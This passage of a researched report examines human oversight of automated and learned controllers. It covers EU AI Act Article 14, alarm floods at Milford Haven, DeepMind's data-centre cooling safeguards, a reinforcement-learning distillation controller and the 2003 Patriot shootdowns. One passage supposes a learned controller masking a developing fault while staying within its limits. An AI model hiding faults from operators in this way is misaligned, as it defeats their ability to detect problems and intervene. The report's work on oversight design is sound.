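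An assistant that needed operators' approval to act could have helped in Ohio, where they had an hour. But it would have needed a correct model of the network, and one wrong line status had already disabled MISO's calculations. It would also have had to recommend cutting off customers, since rearranging the flows would probably not have been enough. In Spain, even advice produced within three seconds would have been useless once the cascade had begun, because a person still had to evaluate it and act. A warning at 12:25 that too few reactors were connected would have been far more useful.

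### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI. In electricity supply, this category covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Price-forecasting software would normally fall outside the category, and so would a conventional relay, because the Act does not count a fixed rule written entirely by people as AI. An assistant that recommends how to prevent an overload is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that it only prepares a human decision, but an operator with five minutes to act may have no other basis for deciding.

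Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to build in suitable measures or specify ones for the user to adopt, in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
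- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires more than having someone press "approve". FirstEnergy's alarm program was not AI, but it would have failed the requirement that operators be able to detect a malfunction. The stop button requirement is harder to apply to a grid, because halting an AI system that was controlling voltage during a rise like the one in Spain could leave nothing in control. Its designers would need a simpler automatic controller to take over. No one could override a bad decision within 24 seconds, either. Because Article 14 ties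 oversight measures to the system's autonomy and setting, a provider might satisfy it with fixed limits and supervision over longer periods, but regulators and courts have yet to say whether that counts as effective oversight.

The EU AI Act's duties for this kind of high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month. High-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so assistants that grid companies install before that date may run for years without having to meet Article 14.

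## Industrial plants: alarm floods and learning controllers

FirstEnergy's operators missed the loss of three power lines because their alarms had stopped. Nine years earlier, two operators at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had too many alarms, with a new one every two or three seconds. Their control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut. Since then many refineries and chemical plants have cut back their alarms, and a few have given part of the operator's work to controllers that learn from data.

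### Four layers of control

The lowest layer of control in a large plant consists of hundreds or thousands of basic feedback loops, each of which holds one reading near its set point. For the cooling valve on the chemical vessel, a common rule is

$$u = u_0 + K_p\, e + K_i \int e \, dt$$

where $u$ is how far the valve is open, $u_0$ is its usual opening, and $e$ is how many degrees too hot the vessel is. Suppose $K_p$ is 4 percentage points per degree and $K_i$ is 1 point per degree per minute. If the vessel stays one degree too hot for 3 minutes, the valve opens by another 7 points. The operator does not need the formula to foresee this. She only has to know that the valve opens when the vessel is hot and goes on opening until it cools.

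Above these loops, many plants have an optimising controller that adjusts dozens of set points together. The usual method is model predictive control. Every minute or so, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the next hour or two and looks for the series of moves with the lowest cost, for example

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (y_k - r)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{N} (\Delta u_k)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the predicted reading $k$ steps ahead, $r$ is the target, $\Delta u_k$ is the size of each move, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the controller avoids large moves. The controller plans a sequence of moves within fixed limits, makes the first one, and recalculates a minute later. An operator may see it reduce the feed to one column because another column, three units downstream, is close to a limit. Such moves are harder to predict than those of a single loop, so operators had to deal with puzzling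 automation well before any controller learned from data.

The operator is the third layer, and she usually works over minutes or hours.

The last layer is the safety instrumented system, which shuts down part of the plant when a reading passes a fixed trip point. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. If a vessel's ordinary temperature sensor sticks at 180 degrees, the feedback loop, the optimising controller and the operator all get the wrong reading, but the safety system's separate sensor can still trigger a shutdown at 205. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, names BS EN 61511, the British version of an international standard, as good practice for these systems. Safety analysts often assume that an operator with a clear alarm and plenty of time will fail to prevent the harm about one time in ten. Designers do not rely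 on operators alone for the worst hazards because a safety system of the standard's second grade must fail less than once in every hundred times it is needed.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An electrical storm disturbed the refinery on a Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil, and most of the site shut down, but operators kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil down into petrol and lighter products. About five hours later, at 13:23, an explosion injured 26 people. Nobody died, partly because few people were at work on a Sunday.

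HSE's investigators traced the explosion to a column called the debutaniser, which separates butane from petrol. Liquid kept flowing into the column while the valve on its outlet was shut. The column filled up and overflowed into the flare system, the pipework that carries unwanted gas away to be burned. The drum that catches liquid in that system also filled up, and its corroded outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, forming a cloud that caught fire some 110 metres away.

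HSE's short summary of the findings, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several failures behind this sequence. The control system showed the outlet valve as open, and the company had not maintained its plant and instruments adequately. It had also made a modification that affected how quickly pumps could empty the flare drum, without assessing the possible consequences.

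A control system often displays the opening it has commanded, which, like the light at Three Mile Island, does not show the valve's actual position. The operators could have checked this signal against the flows. Suppose a column receives 60 cubic metres of liquid an hour, nothing leaves, and it has room for another 30. It will be full in half an hour. A display that subtracted the measured outflow from the inflow would show a difference of 60 at once, regardless of the valve signal. Nobody had built such a display, and according to HSE, the graphics did not give the operators the overviews of the process that they needed.

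They did get alarms, 275 of them in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which is one every

$$\frac{660}{275} = 2.4 \text{ seconds}$$

Even if the two operators had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had less than 5 seconds per alarm to read it, find the equipment, work out what was wrong and act. The priorities were little help because the system displayed 87 per cent of its alarms as high priority, including many that were only informative.

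These numbers have made Milford Haven the standard example of an alarm flood, but they describe only the end of the accident, and the operators had nearly five hours before that. In the time margin formula, $T_{\text{harm}}$ was long, but $t_{\text{diagnose}}$ was longer because they were trying to restore a disturbed plant with a false valve signal and no overview. A shutdown would not have required a diagnosis, just as the FAA could ground aircraft without knowing what was wrong with its network. HSE criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and its full report recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

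### How many alarms an operator can answer

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, five years after the explosion. The main American standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and the international standard IEC 62682 follows it closely. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines their limits:

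| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, plant steady | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Under 5 (ISA-18.2) or 10 (EEMUA 191) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the EEMUA limit for a major upset as fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. The two operators at Milford Haven received 250 alarms per ten minutes between them, so each had about twelve times the limit.

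The limit of one alarm in ten minutes is based on how long an operator needs to deal with each one. The IChemE Safety Centre expects her to take about ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. At that pace, the 275 alarms would have taken about 46 hours to handle. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says that operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple.

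A monthly average can hide an alarm flood. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so the 275 alarms would have raised Milford Haven's average for the month by only 0.06 alarms per period. Even the limit on time in flood allows about 7 hours a month, and those may be the only hours when operators badly need their alarms. A plant manager checking whether the alarm system works should therefore look first at the past year's worst upsets and then at the monthly average.

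Alarm rates on ordinary days still matter, because operators learn from them how seriously to take an alarm. On 25 September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group on human performance, reports that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. If they all went to a single console, that is between two and three every ten minutes, only slightly above the level the IChemE Safety Centre calls poor. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms, or 12 a minute.

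People also find ways to make nuisance alarms less annoying. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes a plant where old alarms filled three or four pages of the summary screen and the alarm horn had been off since the plant was commissioned. The operators there worked without audible alarms, as FirstEnergy's had, but they knew the alarms were silent.

### Alarm rationalisation

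Engineers reduce floods mainly through rationalisation, a review in which a team decides whether each alarm should exist and writes down why. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* presents rationalisation as one step in a ten-step life cycle and argues that companies would have fewer alarms if they thought harder before creating them. Digital control systems made this review necessary because engineers can now add an alarm with a few keystrokes instead of buying and wiring a lamp.

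The work usually goes as follows:

1. The company writes an alarm philosophy, which defines an alarm, sets out how to assign priorities and says who is responsible for what.
2. Engineers list the existing and proposed alarms, and collect safety studies and operators' complaints about them.
3. A team with a facilitator, including operators and process engineers, takes each alarm and asks what causes it, what the operator should do, how long she has and what happens if she does nothing. If there is nothing for her to do, it should not be an alarm.
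4. The team sets the threshold and the priority. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that about 80 per cent of alarms should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high.
5. Engineers put the changes through the plant's approval process, install them and measure the results.

Before the last step, the team can replay the past month's alarms with the proposed changes and count how many would have remained.

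Many plants start with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat most often for no good reason. If the alarm on the chemical vessel sounds at 186 degrees and the temperature hovers between 185.9 and 186.1, it may sound dozens of times an hour. If engineers add a deadband, so that the alarm clears only below 185, it sounds once. This change is cheap and often removes a large part of the load. The IChemE Safety Centre's target is for the ten most frequent alarms to make up less than 1 per cent of the total. A plant can meet that target only if more than 1,000 different alarms go off in the period, and a plant with that many is not quiet. The Centre's outer limit of 5 per cent requires at least 200 different alarms, which makes more sense for a large site but could still mislead a small one.

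Removing bad actors does little to reduce alarm floods, because the alarms in a flood are mostly genuine. When a pump fails, one alarm about the pump would be more useful than twenty about its effects. Engineers can configure the control system to suppress the others automatically while the pump is off. But if the system wrongly registers the pump as stopped, the suppression rule can hide a real alarm about something else.

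### Experiments in a simulated control room

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of supporting operators at a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, into four groups of 23. The first group had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and suggested a shortened list of steps. They analysed data from 87 participants.

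Everyone faced three failures. In the hardest, a fault in the cooling system threatened to overheat the reactor while alarms flooded in, and the participant had to hold the temperature for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could have repaired it. The table gives the main differences between each group and the one before it:

| Failure | Prioritised alarms added | On-screen procedures added | AI advice added |
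|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller on a tank | Fewer alarms | Faster response | Faster recovery, fewer alarms |
| Nitrogen supply to the tank | No clear difference | More "good" results, but fewer of the best | Faster recovery, milder consequences |
| Reactor cooling, with an alarm flood | Fewer errors | Fewer alarms acknowledged | More alarms acknowledged |

Priorities therefore helped most during the alarm flood. The second group had about as many alarms as the first, but fewer of its members let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). This suggests that operators can handle some floods if they know which alarm to answer, though reducing the number of alarms may also be worthwhile.

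The AI advice, by contrast, clearly shortened reaction and recovery times in the two easier failures but made no significant difference to errors in the flood (p = 0.176). An assistant that works best when the operator has time to read its advice is still useful, but the company should not rely on it during an emergency.

These results are not firm evidence about working control rooms. Amazu and colleagues report 96 comparisons between groups, so nearly five would probably fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if the support made no difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the strong effects of AI advice in the easy cases, but it may explain the effect of priorities on errors in the flood. How often operators acknowledge alarms is also an ambiguous measure. Amazu and colleagues interpret frequent acknowledgement in one place as good management and in another as a sign that the operator cannot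 tell which alarm is critical.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that none of the participants followed a supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone during the alarm flood. Many in the fourth group preferred the ordinary procedures to the AI's suggestions. Some tried to follow both at once, thought they conflicted and gave up on the AI, while others used it only when they had no time for the full procedure. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

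The participants had only an hour of training, so experienced operators might have ignored the other alarms more easily. But this plant had only 80 alarms, compared with about 2,000 at Milford Haven.

### Data-centre cooling: from advice to direct control

Google's data centres are the best-known case where operators have handed decisions to a controller that learns. Chillers, pumps and cooling towers remove heat from a data centre's computers, and the best combination of settings for this equipment changes with the weather and the computing load. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some predicted how efficiently the site would use energy after a change of settings. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could discard settings likely to break an operating limit.

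In 2016 DeepMind reported that the system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. At that stage the software recommended settings and operators carried them out. Google said the operators found this took too much effort. The later version chose new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too many for anyone to check properly while doing another job.

In August 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that the software was controlling cooling at several data centres directly, with operators on the loop. Every five minutes it collected the sensor readings, predicted the effects of possible actions, and sent the best permitted one to the site. The companies described these safeguards:

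- Operators set the limits within which the software may choose, and they can take it out of control at any time.
- The software estimates how confident it is about each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks it again against its own limits before carrying it out.
- Monitoring continues after the action, and control passes back automatically if the site goes outside its limits.
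- The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules remain ready on the site, and the transfer to them is gradual so that equipment does not suddenly change speed.

Suppose the confidence check uses five networks, which predict that action A will require 400, 402, 399, 401 and 398 kilowatts, and that action B will require 350, 420, 380, 450 and 300. B looks better because its average is lower, at 380 kilowatts against 400. But if the software adds one standard deviation to each average as a penalty for uncertainty, A scores about 401 and B about 433, so it chooses A. The penalty discourages actions that lead to conditions the data hardly cover. The check fails if all five networks are wrong in the same way, which can easily happen because they learned from the same sensors.

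Google and DeepMind said that direct control cut cooling energy by about 30 per cent on average, up from 12 per cent at the start, because the networks improved as data accumulated. These are the companies' own figures for their own buildings. More important for a supervisor, they said in the same announcement that they had restricted the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability.

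That seems a good trade-off. Suppose a hypothetical site's computers use 10 megawatts, and its cooling used 1 megawatt before the software was installed. Cutting the cooling energy by 30 per cent saves 300 kilowatts. If wider limits raised that to 35 per cent, the site would save another 50 kilowatts, less than half a per cent of its total consumption, but the computers it exists to run would be more likely to overheat. A plant where energy is most of the cost could reasonably choose the wider limits.

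The researchers then tried the approach on buildings that Google did not run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, describes live trials at two sites with the building-controls company Trane. In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices by pursuing a numerical reward, in this case for using less energy. The trials saved about 9 per cent of energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. The researchers had an interest in the result, but figures chosen to vindicate their earlier work would have been larger. Savings of about a tenth are probably a better guide for an ordinary building than the 40 per cent of 2016.

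### Yokogawa's chemical plant

Cooling systems are fairly forgiving to control because water and buildings warm up slowly. In early 2022 the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February. It operated valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep the product pure and the liquid in the column at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. According to the companies, conventional controllers had not managed to do all three, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

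Yokogawa called the trial a world first and said that the column made only products that met the standard. The companies reported no failures during the 840-hour trial, but it took place within a single winter. The controller ran only one column, so some headlines, such as "AI runs chemical plant", were exaggerated.

The later record is more persuasive. The plant passed to a new company, ENEOS Materials, which kept using the controller and formally adopted it in March 2023, after about a year of operation through summer and winter. Yokogawa reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were about 40 per cent lower than under manual operation. Any good automatic controller that could handle the column might have achieved some of that saving.

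In late 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several such controllers were running at the Fadhili gas plant, where they help remove acidic gases from natural gas. They claimed the plant was using 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. These claims also come from the seller and its customer, and nobody independent seems to have checked them. But two companies with a great deal to lose from a bad controller have kept theirs in service, which is some evidence that the controllers work.

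Most plant AI has much less authority. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026) is a marketing article that MIT Technology Review Insights produced in partnership with the industrial software company AVEVA, but its forecast is modest. Rob McGreevy, AVEVA's chief product officer, expects AI in plants to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow and highly repetitive tasks. He also wants much more testing. The article cites a survey in which 66 per cent of manufacturers were using or planning to use AI agents in their operations. That figure combines users with planners, so it gives little indication of how many plants let AI control equipment such as valves.

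### What an operator can foresee of a learned controller

The article also predicts that operators will spend less time approving routine actions and more time setting limits. Limits can make a learned controller predictable even when its individual moves are not. Suppose a controller chooses the temperature of chilled water. The operator allows it to go no lower than $L$ and no higher than $U$, and to move by at most $\delta$ at a time. Starting from $s_0$, the set point after $n$ moves must satisfy

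$$\max(L,\ s_0 - n\delta) \;\le\; s_n \;\le\; \min(U,\ s_0 + n\delta)$$

If the water is at 9 degrees, the limits are 6 and 12, and the controller can move the set point by half a degree every five minutes, the set point in 15 minutes will be between 7.5 and 10.5. The operator cannot tell whether the next move will be up or down, or why. But because the controller's speed is limited, she knows it needs at least half an hour to reach 12 degrees. If 12-degree water would overheat the computers after another 10 minutes, she has at least 40 minutes from the first bad move to intervene.

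The same limit slows good moves. If a chiller fails and the controller needs to lower the set point from 9 to 6, that also takes half an hour. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by letting the controller move quickly towards colder water, which is safe for the computers though wasteful, and only slowly towards warmer water. They have to know which direction is safe, and on a distillation column both may be dangerous.

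A controller can keep every action within its limits and still cause an accident. At Milford Haven a flow into the column was normal, and a shut outlet valve was allowed, but together they filled the column. A learned controller restricted to the normal range of each valve could produce the same combination. The limits therefore have to cover combinations of actions and their effects, for example by requiring the controller to cut the feed when more liquid enters than leaves for several minutes. They also depend on accurate readings. A rule that allowed the feed only while the outlet valve was open would not have stopped it at Milford Haven, because the system showed the shut valve as open. An independent level sensor that stops the feed would be safer, and it would protect the column from the operator's mistakes as well as the controller's.

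A controller can also hide a fault while staying within its limits, as in Bainbridge's example of the slowly clogging cooling system. A learned controller might do this by adjusting six valves at once, none of them far enough to attract attention. Operators could catch some of these faults if the screen showed how close each setting was to its limit and what the conventional controller would have done. A growing difference between the two controllers' choices would show operators where to look, though it would not prove that anything was wrong, since a better controller ought to make different choices. Experiments on transparency could test whether explaining each move would help more.

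Operators can also learn how a controller tends to behave. One Google operator was impressed that the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy. After seeing this, he could expect it the next winter. But a controller that keeps learning may start to behave differently, and the operator's mental model then goes out of date. Plants can avoid this by freezing the controller between scheduled updates, testing each new version and telling operators how its behaviour has changed. This loses some of the improvement that Google saw over time, but updating every few months would keep most of it.

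Returning to conventional control works only if somebody can still supervise it. Google's fallback is another automatic controller with familiar rules. On the ENEOS column, operators used to adjust the valves by hand, and each year of successful automatic control leaves fewer people who have done so. The plant could have operators run the column by hand for one day a month. If the controller saves the same amount every day, this would give up about 3 per cent of the savings.

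## Air defence: Patriot missile crews in 2003 and the rules since

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot crews also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Crews relied on the same automation for the successes and the mistakes. They rarely had more than a minute to judge it, and they could not undo a hit on the wrong aircraft.

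### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, called the engagement control station, where the crew sit at consoles. When the radar detects an object, the software works out its speed, height and course. It then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The battery also sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This exchange is known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, because its transponder may have failed.

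The crew add information the software lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are due to fly, and check whether the rules of engagement allow them to fire. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. An Air Force command holds overall authority over engagements, though in March 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so she is in-the-loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless she stops it, so she is on-the-loop. She can also abort the missile after launch.

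The time available depends on the target. Suppose an object flies straight at the battery at speed $v$, and the radar starts tracking it at distance $R$. For an interceptor with average speed $u$ to hit it at distance $r$, the launch has to come

$$t = \frac{R - r}{v} - \frac{r}{u}$$

after tracking begins. The first term is the time the object takes to reach the meeting point, and the second is the interceptor's flight time.

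As an example, take a tracking distance of 100 kilometres and an interceptor that averages 1 kilometre a second. An aircraft approaches at 0.25 kilometres a second, and the interceptor can usefully hit it between 70 and 30 kilometres away. A ballistic missile approaches at 1.5 kilometres a second, and the useful range is 30 to 20 kilometres. An operator in semi-automatic mode can wait until the last useful moment to approve, whereas the machine in automatic mode fires at the first. These are round numbers for illustration, not Patriot's actual performance:

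| Target | Semi-automatic: time to approve | Automatic: time to stop the launch | Automatic: further time to abort in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 seconds | 50 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Ballistic missile | 33 seconds | 17 seconds | 30 seconds |

Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice a ballistic missile, 10 to check its track, 10 to decide and 3 to press a button. In semi-automatic mode, she has 5 seconds to spare. In automatic mode, the interceptor launches 11 seconds before she finishes, but she still has 19 seconds to abort it. She can therefore use her veto only if she keeps checking after the launch, when she has most reason to think the decision has already been made.

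### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

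The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did.

The software classified the aircraft as a missile using criteria that covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry considered these criteria far too broad and thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, also attributes the error to the broad criteria, noting that the system mistook one of a pair of aircraft for a missile even though it measured speed, height and angle of descent. An operator who knew Iraq's weapons well might have questioned the classification at the time, but the crew's training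 had concentrated on generic threats, with little on Iraq's or on recognising false alarms.

The missing IFF signal had two causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly, but like the light at Three Mile Island, they showed only what someone had commanded. The battery could also have tried a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The inquiry suggested that the battery's poor communications might have contributed to the missing codes. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

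The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact, but that includes the missile's flight and perhaps other steps. Getting a second opinion might have taken 115 seconds, nearly twice the time they had: 15 to query the aircraft, 20 to raise the neighbouring battery, 30 for it to pass on the question, 30 for headquarters to check and 20 for the reply. The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But holding fire would have seemed reckless to a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them.

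The Ministry of Defence's summary does not give the battery's operating mode, but it describes the crew deciding whether to engage, which suggests that the battery would not have fired without their approval. If so, the crew were in the loop, but their involvement did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down. They approved a classification that they had almost no independent way to check.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers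 modify the Tornado's cockpit warnings to cover every type of IFF failure. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew to an IFF failure in time to use the procedures for flying without it.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could select a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

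There are two accounts of what happened, one from Hawley and one from Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

| | Central Command's summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw | Two batteries and a command centre took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile | A false ballistic-missile track, later put down to electromagnetic interference |
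| The order | Launch two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
| Why the missile flew | The command centre had ordered it | The battery was in automatic mode, so a ready launcher fired |
| Discipline | Central Command decided that none was warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion's tactical director |

The accounts may be closer than they seem. Hawley says that in automatic mode the director's order amounted to an order to engage, so an investigator might reasonably have recorded it as one. Central Command could also have rejected the board's recommendation. But the accounts differ on what the director intended. In Hawley's version, he wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and when it switched on its seeker near the expected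 meeting point, it detected the F/A-18.

If Hawley is right, the machine followed a simple rule: in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires. Its operators could have learned this in a minute, but the launch still wasn't predictable in the sense used here, because a trained operator failed to foresee it. Commanders had improvised a safeguard from a setting that existed for another purpose. "Ready" normally describes a preparation, but with the batteries in automatic mode, making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The mistake might have been prevented by a console that displayed "will fire when ready" beside any live track, or by requiring a separate command to fire.

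In Central Command's account, the agreement between the two batteries made everyone "increasingly confident". Agreement is weaker evidence when the observers are prone to the same mistakes, as two Patriot radars are when they run the same software and look at the same patch of sky. A report from another kind of radar, or from whoever was directing the aircraft, would have been better evidence than a report from a third Patriot battery.

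In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded system had contributed. The board that recommended a reprimand blamed the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. His defence of the director seems right, although aborting the missile was the last chance to save the aircraft.

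### Training crews to trust the machine

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made decades earlier. Engineers adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few harmless objects to deal with there, and in a nuclear war its commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered skies, where its rigid rules work poorly on ambiguous tracks. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

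That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army became more confident in the system than Hawley thought it should be. It then assigned less experienced operators and trained them less. Much of the training consisted of drills that crews could pass by carrying out the steps in the right order, without learning to judge whether the system was right.

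The Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the software, and that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. The nine ballistic missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. They fired at only 11 targets in all, including the nine missiles, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. An operator deciding whether to fire needs the second figure, because it is a rough estimate of the chance that a target the system classifies as hostile is friendly. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, that figure would have been 0.2 per cent, so how much operators should trust the system depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft as well as on the system itself.

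Hawley proposes three remedies:

- Crews and commanders should treat the system as fallible. They should build up trust through experience and learn which situations call for extra checks.
- Operators should train on difficult cases that deepen their understanding of the system, and stay in the job long enough to become experts.
- Developers should test designs with skilled operators early on, while there is still time to change them. The usual sequence postpones most evaluation until the system is nearly finished.

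*Machine Failing* supports the third remedy. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when military users give feedback only at the final tests, and uses an earlier Patriot failure as an illustration. In February 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and a rounding error lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After 100 hours without a restart, the error was

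$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Congressional auditors found that the Army had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. An instruction to restart the system every eight hours would have been enough, even for a crew that did not understand the arithmetic.

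Hawley has a stake in his diagnosis of the 2003 shootdowns, because he had warned the Army about automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. He and his colleagues did not publish a version of that paper until 2005. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training, which makes his account more convincing.

Expertise alone might not have saved the Tornado, however. Its crew needed a working transponder, and the battery needed narrower criteria and a link to headquarters, none of which depends on operators thinking clearly in the middle of the night. The inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have been enough to prevent the engagement.

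Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's study of the shootdowns, described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such work, and doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system at all. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

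After 2003, the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, that operators still moved on before becoming proficient, and that similar errors occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### When there is no time for approval

The Air Force reacted to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, since a ballistic missile can arrive before the crew gets permission to fire. By luck, there were no more missiles to intercept.

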